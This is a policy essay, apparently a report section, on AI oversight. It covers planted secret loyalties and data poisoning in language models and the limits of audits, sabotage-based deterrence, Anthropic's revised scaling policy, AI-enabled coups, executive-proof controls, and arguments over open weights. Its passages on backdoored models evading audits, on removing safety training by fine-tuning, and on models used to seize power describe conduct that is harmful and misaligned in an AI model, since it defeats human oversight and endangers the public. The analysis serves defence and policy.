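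The experiment did not test the most alarming possibility, because these small models had learned a narrow pattern and did not look for their own opportunities to help the politician. The pattern was also unreliable. When an AI auditor that knew all the details held freer conversations with the three models, the loyalty appeared in only 40% to 50% of them. The smallest model gave loyal-looking answers even more often before anyone had tampered with it, so an auditor needs a clean model for comparison. Planting the loyalty took a training file of about 60,000 conversations, while a simple trigger in the same set-up took fewer than 1,000 examples. The figure of 250 documents is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to plant a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that examine the weights, which may detect more.

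### The defenders' advantages

Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years, but argues that they are easier to defend against than misalignment that arises on its own. A catastrophe would require three conditions at once: the attacker can instil the loyalty as intended, the model can hide it, and the model is capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. Banerjee thinks developers' models already meet, or nearly meet, the first condition. He expects them to meet the third once AI can do AI research unaided, because a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* places the danger at a similar point, when AI matches human experts at AI research.

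The defenders' main advantage is that a secret loyalty has a beneficiary. Banerjee counts about 25 priority suspects, or between 500 and 2,000 people including everyone with access to a leading company's training systems. An auditor can test a model for loyalty to each of them, but nobody can list all the goals a misaligned model might have. Defenders who catch the attacker can also dismiss or prosecute that person and retrain the model with more confidence, whereas misalignment may return in the next training run for the same reasons.

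Banerjee adds that an attacker would probably need an AI system's help to plant a loyalty, and would have to give it instructions in ordinary language, which the company can monitor. A single attacker is also unlikely to have corrupted every company's models, so a government that suspected one model could have other companies' models check its work. Defenders could also plant loyalties in their own test models to learn what traces the process leaves, though he calls this a weak claim.

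The short list of suspects helps, and the proof of concept gives some idea of how much. If each attempt with the right name has an independent 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of finding it. Testing 2,000 names this way takes 44,000 attempts, which software can manage. But the attempts are not really independent, and direct questions failed to expose one of the models that Lamerton and Roger had trained on more diluted data. A model that could recognise an audit would be even harder to expose.

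The other advantages depend on the state of the industry. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull well ahead of the rest, which would leave no equally capable model to check the leader's. Prosecution is little threat to a foreign intelligence service. Monitoring instructions works only if the company keeps complete logs that the attacker cannot alter, which is doubtful when the attacker may be a senior executive. Banerjee was not confident that companies had the necessary monitoring and security.

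He is comparing sabotage with misalignment, so he can be right even if sabotage is hard to prevent. His points suggest how a government could help. It buys AI from several companies, so it can compare their models, and it has intelligence about who might want to corrupt them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that teams from American intelligence agencies test developers' defences, and that the government write voluntary standards, set up a channel for sharing warnings and pay for research. These measures are forms of assistance and need the developers' cooperation.

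### Sabotage as a deterrent

States have sabotaged one another's technology before. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. In Operation Merlin, the CIA passed flawed nuclear designs to Iran. Both operations relied on secrecy, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rival powers will also threaten sabotage to keep one another from building superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is a technology executive.

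*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of a superintelligence might invent weapons that let it dominate all other states, perhaps even those with nuclear arms. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully, and they would also suffer if it escaped control. They would therefore want to stop the project, and at present they probably could, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres, a fragile supply of chips and companies with weak security. Each power, knowing this, would hold back from seeking sole control. The paper calls this result "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Rivals could use covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. The paper says it is describing a situation that may soon exist and is not calling for attacks.

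The main criticism is that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, with no obvious moment to respond. A rival may not be able to see how far a project has got, and an attack on it may fail or only delay it. The threat of sabotage may not be believable either, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also stresses the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can observe and sabotage the other, but suggests that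 states could improve both abilities.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the comparison with nuclear retaliation is misleading because sabotage would come before the dangerous system existed, so a state would not need to survive a first strike to respond. They offer one fairly clear red line, the start of fully automated AI research, which they expect to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think a vague threat can work, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid.

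That answers the objection about red lines reasonably well, but another objection is stronger. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observed that a state loses about as much by stopping a project as by having it destroyed. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 and its rivals have a 70% chance of disabling the project. If the state loses no more when its project is disabled than when it abandons the project, continuing has an expected value of 30 and stopping has a value of zero, so the threat doesn't deter it. The threat works only if failure also brings additional losses of more than about 43, such as losses from a wider war. But the larger those additional losses are, the more the state making the threat has to fear as well.

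Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still slow a determined rival, by forcing it to spend money on protection, and would reveal its intentions. That is plausible, but the project would be held back by force, and stability would depend on how patiently the rival responded.

### When a company becomes the target

In this theory states threaten one another, but in the United States private companies build the models. A foreign government would decide whether to attack a company based partly on what it believed about the company's next training run. The company could not negotiate red lines, promise restraint on behalf of its country or strike back. It might not recognise an attack, because training runs go wrong for many innocent reasons and a saboteur as careful as Stuxnet's designers would make the damage look like an ordinary fault. An intelligence agency may be better placed to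 tell sabotage from an accident.

The theory also makes a company's spending on security a matter of foreign policy. The argument from theft favours making the newest models as hard to reach as possible, but *Superintelligence Strategy* says that security strong enough to keep out a superpower is implausible and likely to provoke rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might consider preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the theory on similar grounds, arguing that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

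None of this is a good reason for a company to have weak security today. It also lets in criminals, whose access does nothing for deterrence. And if deterrence relies on foreign spies being able to enter a company's network, those spies can also secretly corrupt its model. Security seriously conflicts with deterrence only near the top of RAND's scale, where protection would shut out even the leading states. Deciding whether to go that far requires weighing the risk of theft against the risk of war, and a company has neither the information nor the authority to do that. AI Frontiers notes that the scheme would also place data centres in rural areas to avoid civilian deaths in an attack, though the people who work there would still be in danger.

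The theory can matter even if a government does not accept it. If a rival's leaders believed that an American company was about to automate AI research, they might act on that belief whether or not it was true. Officials who did not know the company's plans could not correct a mistaken belief or warn the company in time.

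## The argument from distrust of the developers

Some advocates of oversight regard AI companies and their leaders as a main source of danger, and not just as likely victims of spies, because a chief executive can order changes to a model that a foreign saboteur would have to break in to make. People in the industry have felt this distrust too. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and did not trust those leaders with such a powerful technology. By 2026, some safety researchers thought the same of Anthropic.

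The distrust rests on three separate claims: that competition makes well-meaning companies careless, that companies weaken their promises when these become burdensome, and that a few people with sole control of very capable AI could use it to seize power. A reader can accept the first two claims and still find the third far-fetched, because competition could make companies careless even if everyone in the industry were decent, while a seizure of power needs somebody willing to attempt it.

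### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is a good test of whether developers keep their promises under competition, because the company has a reputation for caution and publishes each version. The first version, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

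Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, those others would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

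| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if its safeguards fall behind, whatever its rivals do | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |
| Standard of safety | Anthropic brings the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level | Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone |
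| Future safeguards | Specific lists of controls | A strong argument that the risk is contained |
| Public reports on overall risk | No such requirement | A report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| Internal governance | A senior official responsible for the policy, and a way for staff to report breaches | Much the same |

Anthropic also kept its protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, and said it would maintain or improve them. Its list of versions shows that it has revised the policy three times since, most recently in May.

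Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It will delay if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race against at least one rival without strong safety measures, which is when Anthropic would lose the most business by pausing. Anthropic may then go ahead, but if the risks its rivals pose are a major part of its justification, the risk report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

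Anthropic's reasoning could be right, but that depends on how its presence affects its rivals. Suppose a careful company adds an independent 2% chance of catastrophe by staying in the race, and its only rival would run a 10% risk if left alone. Staying lowers the total risk only if the careful company's example and research bring the rival's risk below about 8.2%. If its presence makes the rival hurry instead, staying raises the total risk. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the company making the judgment would lose money by leaving.

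Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any lab worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, since Anthropic kept a good part of the policy and gave its reasons for changing the rest. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because keeping it might become burdensome, before the promise had stopped any model. A government that relies on such promises should expect labs to drop them at about the point where they would start to matter.

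Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the change, so the change is also evidence about competition. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Each could have slowed his own company without waiting for the others, though all three may have been sincere but unwilling to go first.

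### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, yet is racing "to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its safety branding to court investors, weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and they conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

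*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists signatories who seldom agree about AI, from safety researchers to people who want it built as fast as possible. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The range of names shows that more than one faction distrusts Anthropic. It is weak evidence of what happens inside the company, which few of the best-known signatories have seen for themselves, so the charges need separate evidence.

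The text of the policy shows that the charge about pledges is correct in substance. But the signatories' word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published the new version with its reasons, and the press reported the change, including the video-game magazine PC Gamer in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The best evidence on racing is a list that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the AI companies, drew up in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces it. The list includes heavy spending on computing to speed up Anthropic's own AI research, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

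The charge about regulation mostly concerns a draft federal bill that Anthropic showed to a few congressional offices and that leaked in October. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Calvin thought it would make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language, and left out some things it would like to see in law. Amodei added that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of California's AI safety law than the one that passed. The company's record on regulation is mixed and only partly self-serving.

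Anthropic's general answer to its critics is that it wants a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", so that developers would compete on safety. Amodei had given Calvin a fuller reply in October, listing choices that cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He accepted that Anthropic had made some mistakes, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and argued that a company can influence others far more from the frontier.

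Anthropic's sacrifices are good evidence that it cares about safety, but they don't rebut the claim that competition leads even companies that care to cut corners. Amodei's point about influence may well be true, but it could justify continuing in almost any circumstances, because any pause long enough for Anthropic to lose its place at the frontier would also reduce its influence.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine developers and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not to Anthropic. The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but object that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. That is a reason for investors and recruits to be sceptical of Anthropic, but a government deciding whom to inspect has at least as much reason to look at the companies that failed.

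### How AI could make a coup easier

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider people who would deliberately use AI to take power, rather than companies that cause harm through carelessness. They note that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can limit what a leader does by refusing to cooperate. AI systems that could replace these people would remove that limit. The paper describes three ways this could help someone stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

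The most visible way is for an institution to use AI that is openly loyal to its leader. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. Their makers have trained them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots may therefore carry out an illegal order from the head of state that human soldiers might have refused.

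AI systems could also have secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions that a saboteur might plant. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think company leaders are the most likely source. A chief executive who had replaced the engineers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to that executive. That generation would do the same to its successors until loyal systems reached the army, possibly without any other human knowing.

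The third possibility is that a few executives or officials keep exclusive access to the most capable AI. They could use it to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a political campaign. They might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that stopped other forces from intervening.

The paper lists heads of state and military officials, as well as company leaders, as likely culprits. A president is better placed to demand obedient robots, while an executive is better placed to build a secret loyalty into an AI system. The argument is therefore only partly about distrust of developers, and it is a reason both to oversee the companies and to be careful about who oversees them.

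The evidence consists of scenarios and reasoning, since nobody has attempted such a coup. The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and the two kinds of loyalty matter only once armies or governments depend on AI. AI hacking has advanced quickly since the paper appeared in April 2025, but breaking into an unmonitored test network requires far less capability than controlling an army. Military use of AI is also growing. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military applications but had reversed those policies by 2026. Selling AI to an army makes the loyalties of those systems more important, though it is not in itself a step towards a coup.

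### If several companies are level

A coup seems easiest if one company's AI is far ahead, because nobody else would have AI good enough to detect or resist the coup. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher with a single leading project but still serious with several. How much the lead matters depends on how the coup is carried out.

The concern that an executive could abuse exclusive access to advanced AI relies heavily on one company being ahead of its rivals. An executive whose AI can break into military networks has much less of an advantage if the army defends those networks with a rival's equally capable AI. The executive would need either a lead long enough to act on or accomplices at the other companies.

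Competition helps guard against secret loyalties if customers have rival companies' models check one another, as Banerjee suggested. But if an army bought its robots in equal shares from four suppliers, one disloyal supplier would control a quarter of the force. That could be enough to seize power, if a few battalions have sometimes been enough. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects a country only if the rest of the force would resist.

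Building AI that is openly loyal to a head of state hardly depends on one developer having a lead over the others. A president who wanted obedient robots could choose the most compliant of several suppliers, and competition for the contract might make them more willing to comply.

Today's close race is therefore some protection against an executive's coup, though it may not last. According to the paper, the leading project is likely to improve faster than the rest once AI does most AI research, so a lead of a few months could grow into a much larger one. Competition worsens one of the critics' worries by making companies careless, but eases another by stopping any one company from becoming dominant. A government that merged the companies into one project to end the race would make a coup easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise against such centralisation unless other risks make it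 necessary.

### Audits, published policies, whistleblowers and shared access

If competition is what makes companies careless, the remedy is a minimum standard that applies to all of them. Anthropic agrees, at least in principle. Its policy says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety argument is good enough.

Published safety policies let outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises and see when it changes them, but they don't prevent such changes. Where a law mainly holds a company to its own framework, as California's does, the company can reduce its obligations by rewriting that framework or drafting a weaker one to comply with the law. Calvin accuses Anthropic of drafting a weaker one, saying that its separate "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei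 defends that framework, too, as necessary flexibility. A legislature could settle the matter by writing minimum requirements into the law.

Auditors can examine material that a company would rather not publish. To find a secret loyalty, Forethought wants them to examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. Lamerton and Roger's experiment with planted loyalties showed that only questioning a model is not enough, so auditors would need substantial access. They would also have to repeat the audit after each new training run.

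Employees may notice misconduct that an auditor misses. Anthropic allows its staff to report breaches of its policy anonymously, lets them choose who receives the report and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop people from raising safety concerns. These protections are useful, but the reports stay within the company, though it "may" tell the public about a serious one that proves true. An employee who suspected the chief executive and the board would need a legal right to go to someone outside.

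If several independent bodies can use a company's best models, its leaders cannot keep the models' abilities to themselves. But the argument from malicious use supports giving fewer people access to dangerous models, and each extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. One compromise is for courts, legislators and independent researchers to use the model on the developer's servers, without getting copies of the weights. The developer could then cut them off in a crisis, unless the law or the system's design prevented it.

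### Controls that apply to the chief executive

Most of the security measures that RAND recommends keep out unauthorized people. They do little against a chief executive, who has authorized access and can order an engineer to change a model. Some could help a dishonest executive. Letting only a few dozen people access the weights makes theft harder, but it also leaves fewer people who could witness misconduct. Dividing research into compartments hides it from spies, but also from colleagues who might otherwise notice that something was wrong.

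Other controls work against outsiders and insiders alike, provided that nobody is exempt.

| Control | Effect on an outside thief | Effect on a dishonest executive |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks and guarded buildings | Keeps the thief out | Very little, since the executive may enter |
| Fewer people with access | Leaves fewer people to bribe or trick | May help the executive by removing witnesses |
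| Two people must approve any change to a model | One stolen password is not enough | Useful if the second person can safely refuse |
| Records that nobody can alter | Can reveal a break-in | Can reveal misuse, if someone independent reads them |
| Limits on what internal AI systems will do | A hijacked account is less useful | The systems refuse to plant a loyalty, whoever asks |

Forethought recommends security that is "robust against senior executives". Anthropic similarly recommends that companies with AI that can greatly speed up research have controls to stop even their chief executives from getting around rules on internal use. This is part of its advice to the industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own. Anthropic's plans for itself include keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by humans or AI systems.

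Such logs would help against spies, disloyal engineers and misaligned models, and a company has its own reasons to keep them. They restrain its leaders only if the leaders cannot switch them off or choose who reads them. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. That arrangement is reasonable for ordinary risks, but not when the risk comes from one of them. Keeping a copy of the records outside the company would be safer, though it would give thieves another copy to steal.

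A determined leader might dismantle these controls before seizing power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept this, but argue that no one person could remove some of the controls, and that people may never consider a coup unless they see an easy opportunity. Removing a control also takes time and may alert others to a plan that relies on secrecy.

### Lawsuits, customers and staff

Defenders reply that the companies already face plenty of restraints. Victims can sue, customers and investors can leave, and employees can resign or speak to the press.

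Lawsuits are a serious threat to companies this rich. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading, according to Nolan, and had slipped closer to $1 trillion by late November. Damages of $50 billion would hurt the company but probably not bankrupt it, so the objection that a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes applies only to the very largest disasters. Proving responsibility is the harder problem. If a company causes $10 billion of damage and victims can prove its responsibility one time in four, it can expect to pay $2.5 billion on average, which gives it too little reason to be careful. Audits and incident records would improve those odds, so oversight can make liability work better, but neither would help much after a successful coup or an AI takeover.

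Reputation matters especially to a company that sells itself as safe, and Anthropic's record of costly choices suggests that reputation has some effect. But a company does not reliably suffer for weakening its promises. Investors bought Anthropic's shares in the largest public offering ever, nine months after it dropped the commitment to pause and one day after the statement by the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic had warned them in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They may have thought the critics were wrong, or that the profits were worth the risk. Later falls in the share price don't show what investors thought of the weaker promises either, since share prices move for many reasons.

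Staff have had more visible influence. On 9 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because AI might cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention surged in the following days and how the chief executives' calls for a slowdown increased it. Coxon later spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's offices, but the company still went public on schedule. Resignations can also add to the race, as they did when dissenters left OpenAI and founded a competitor.

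Staff protect against a coup better than the other two restraints do, because an executive cannot secretly retrain a model or take over an army's robots if the people needed to do it refuse. That protection will weaken as companies hand more of their work to AI. An official who relies on it therefore needs to know how many people at each company must still agree before anyone can change a model, and how many of them could refuse without losing their jobs.

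## Objections to government oversight

Every argument so far gives officials a reason to learn more about AI companies or control more of what they do. Many critics accept that the dangers are real but doubt that restrictions can contain them. Others are more afraid of what officials would do with the added power.

### Strengthening the targets

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed an influential alternative to restriction in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal because they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and because they expect it to take decades to transform society, since people and organisations change slowly. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI's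 effects will be minor. Against catastrophic risks, the paper recommends resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

A year later they applied this to misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, if it burdens someone other than the culprit, or if it bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. An order to withhold a model because criminals might misuse it has the first two features even if a legislature approves it.

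Critics' main objection is that restrictions on AI will not last. Nuclear non-proliferation required decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. The closest equivalent for AI is computing power, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, and a single Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips. But controls on chips mostly affect the newest models. As Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, training the best model gets more expensive each year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets much cheaper. Something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

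Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Similarly, a government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from criminals forever could begin by overseeing a few AI companies but would later have to police downloads and eventually home computers.

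Kapoor and Narayanan therefore challenge supporters of restriction to name their limits and say whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or stop researchers from moving between countries. The demand is fair, because governments have gone too far before. The US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

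The measures they prefer include AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. These help whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. Evidence from autumn 2026 supports their view, since the NCSC judged that good basic security would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

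Kapoor and Narayanan's historical comparison is less convincing. They point out that for years automated tools have found software flaws better than humans can, that anyone could download these tools, and that they came to be used mainly for defense. But an attacker who found a flaw with these tools still had skilled work to do, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra carried out an entire break-in by itself. They also acknowledge that the internet's early years were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

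### What a delay is worth

Hospitals and power companies need time to improve their security, so there is a case for restricting a model while they do. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a new ability appears at the frontier and when it spreads to everyone. She supports limited efforts to lengthen it, provided people use the time.

In an invented example, a new model can break into 10,000 organisations, and defenders secure 1,000 of them a month. If criminals get an equally capable model after four months, 6,000 organisations are still exposed. Delaying the criminals' access by another three months reduces that to 3,000. Doubling the speed of repairs without the delay reduces it to 2,000, and doing both reduces it to zero. Faster repairs achieve more than the delay here, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the delay still protects thousands of organisations.

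Some critics of government oversight accept, in an essay on misuse, that restricting access might help in the short run and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but insist that resilience, now the most neglected defence, must become central. The dispute is mostly about which policy should come first and how long a restriction should last.

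Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why resilience is neglected. They say it needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government does not manage very well, while a president can restrict a few companies alone. This is a problem for their own proposal, because if the government is bad at building defences, hospitals may still be exposed when dangerous models arrive, and even a short delay becomes more valuable. But a policy of delay alone is fragile too, because a single discovery that made training much cheaper could suddenly end the protection.

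Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, makes a broader case against controlling development. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but argues that dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions pursue frontier research, so no country can decide which capabilities exist. That is probably true over several years but much less so over several months, because only a handful of companies build the newest models and most of the world's high-end computing capacity is in the United States.

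Resilience also mainly addresses misuse. Toner says her argument does not cover an AI takeover, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but no experience of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Better security against outsiders would not protect a hospital whose own AI model had a secret loyalty. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to stay in control of AI, but the break-in at Hugging Face the next year makes that harder to assume. With Rishi Bommasani, they now plan to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. Their first results suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

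To prepare for a new kind of attack, defenders such as power companies also need somebody to test the newest models and warn them. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers among the measures that both sides support. Their argument therefore gives little reason to oppose inspection, though it is a good one against permanent licensing.

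### The case for open weights

Restrictions on open-weight models harm countries that lack AI chips, as well as the companies. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, examines this problem in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those have regions with the chips that AI needs. The United States and China have 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world has 52. A country without this equipment cannot train a frontier model, but it can download a smaller open-weight model and adapt it on ordinary servers. Without open weights, its government would have to send its data to a foreign company.

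Gomes predicts that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people will use unapproved models, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules, which would move activity to places where nobody can audit it. He cites as evidence a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, despite American export controls. Files are easier to smuggle than chips. But the case doesn't show that export controls failed, because nobody knows how many more chips would have crossed the border without them.

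Open weights also spread power. A coup by an executive or an official is easier if a small group has exclusive access to the best AI, and nobody can take back a model that thousands of organisations have downloaded. Open weights also help outside researchers, who may not get a company's permission for work that could embarrass it. Lamerton and Roger could plant a secret loyalty in Qwen and test ways of finding it because anyone may download and retrain that model. However, the largest model they used was far smaller than frontier models, so a lot of useful research does not need the newest weights.

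Gomes's argument is weaker on the removal of safeguards. He cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. He concludes that restricting weights leaves the more fundamental weakness in place. Some of that weakness does remain, but a company that runs the fine-tuning service can screen the examples, block the customer and repair the fault. It can't do any of this once the customer has a copy of the weights.

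Gomes accepts that open weights give a country independence but also let people remove the safeguards. He proposes building controls into the chips to address this. A chip could keep a verifiable record of training runs and limit the computing available to unapproved work, and an international body like the nuclear inspectorate would supervise the system. This oversight would be far more extensive than a rule about releasing weights, since it could cover every data centre that used the chips. Older chips lack these features, and Gomes lists civil liberties among the difficulties. People who defend open weights because they distrust governments would have even more reason to object to this system.

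A smaller compromise is to delay the release of weights only for models much more capable than any that people can already download. Toner sees value in the current practice, in which open models match the frontier only after months or years. Such a rule would leave nearly all open-weight models unaffected. The countries Gomes has in mind would have to wait longer for the most capable models, but they mostly run smaller ones.

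### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on open-weight models from China. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs found that American start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. They call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

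Hidden behaviour is a reasonable worry. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers need not send any data to China, but it cannot be sure what the developer trained the model to do. Lamerton and Roger's experiment showed that a loyalty planted in a model can be hard to find, but it did not show that any Chinese developer has planted one.

The report also complicates the case for restricting American weights. These companies could have paid for closed American models but chose open Chinese ones, as Gomes would predict. If American developers stopped releasing weights, more customers would probably do the same. The chairs seem to recognise this, because they recommend building up American open models and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That bar restricts where people may use a model, which is easier to enforce than a ban on downloading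 it.

### David Sacks and voluntary testing

Some critics object to giving the government even a voluntary role. On 21 May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an order inviting AI companies to submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser until March, phoned him that morning. Trump called off the signing about three hours before it was due to start.

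Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites *Politico*'s reporting that Sacks feared voluntary testing would work as a licensing system in practice and slow down new models. Sacks also feared that a later administration could easily make the testing compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied Trump, and their companies would have been subject to the testing, though that interest does not make the argument wrong. A week earlier, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs.

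In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) replied that the draft had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing and was about as mild as a serious response could be. They acknowledged that a company that submitted its model would release it later than one that did not, that officials could favour some firms when choosing "trusted partners" for early access, and that testers might be overwhelmed. One critic, Neil Chilson, pointed out that companies had once released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would be examining about six models at once under a 90-day review, or about two under a 30-day review.

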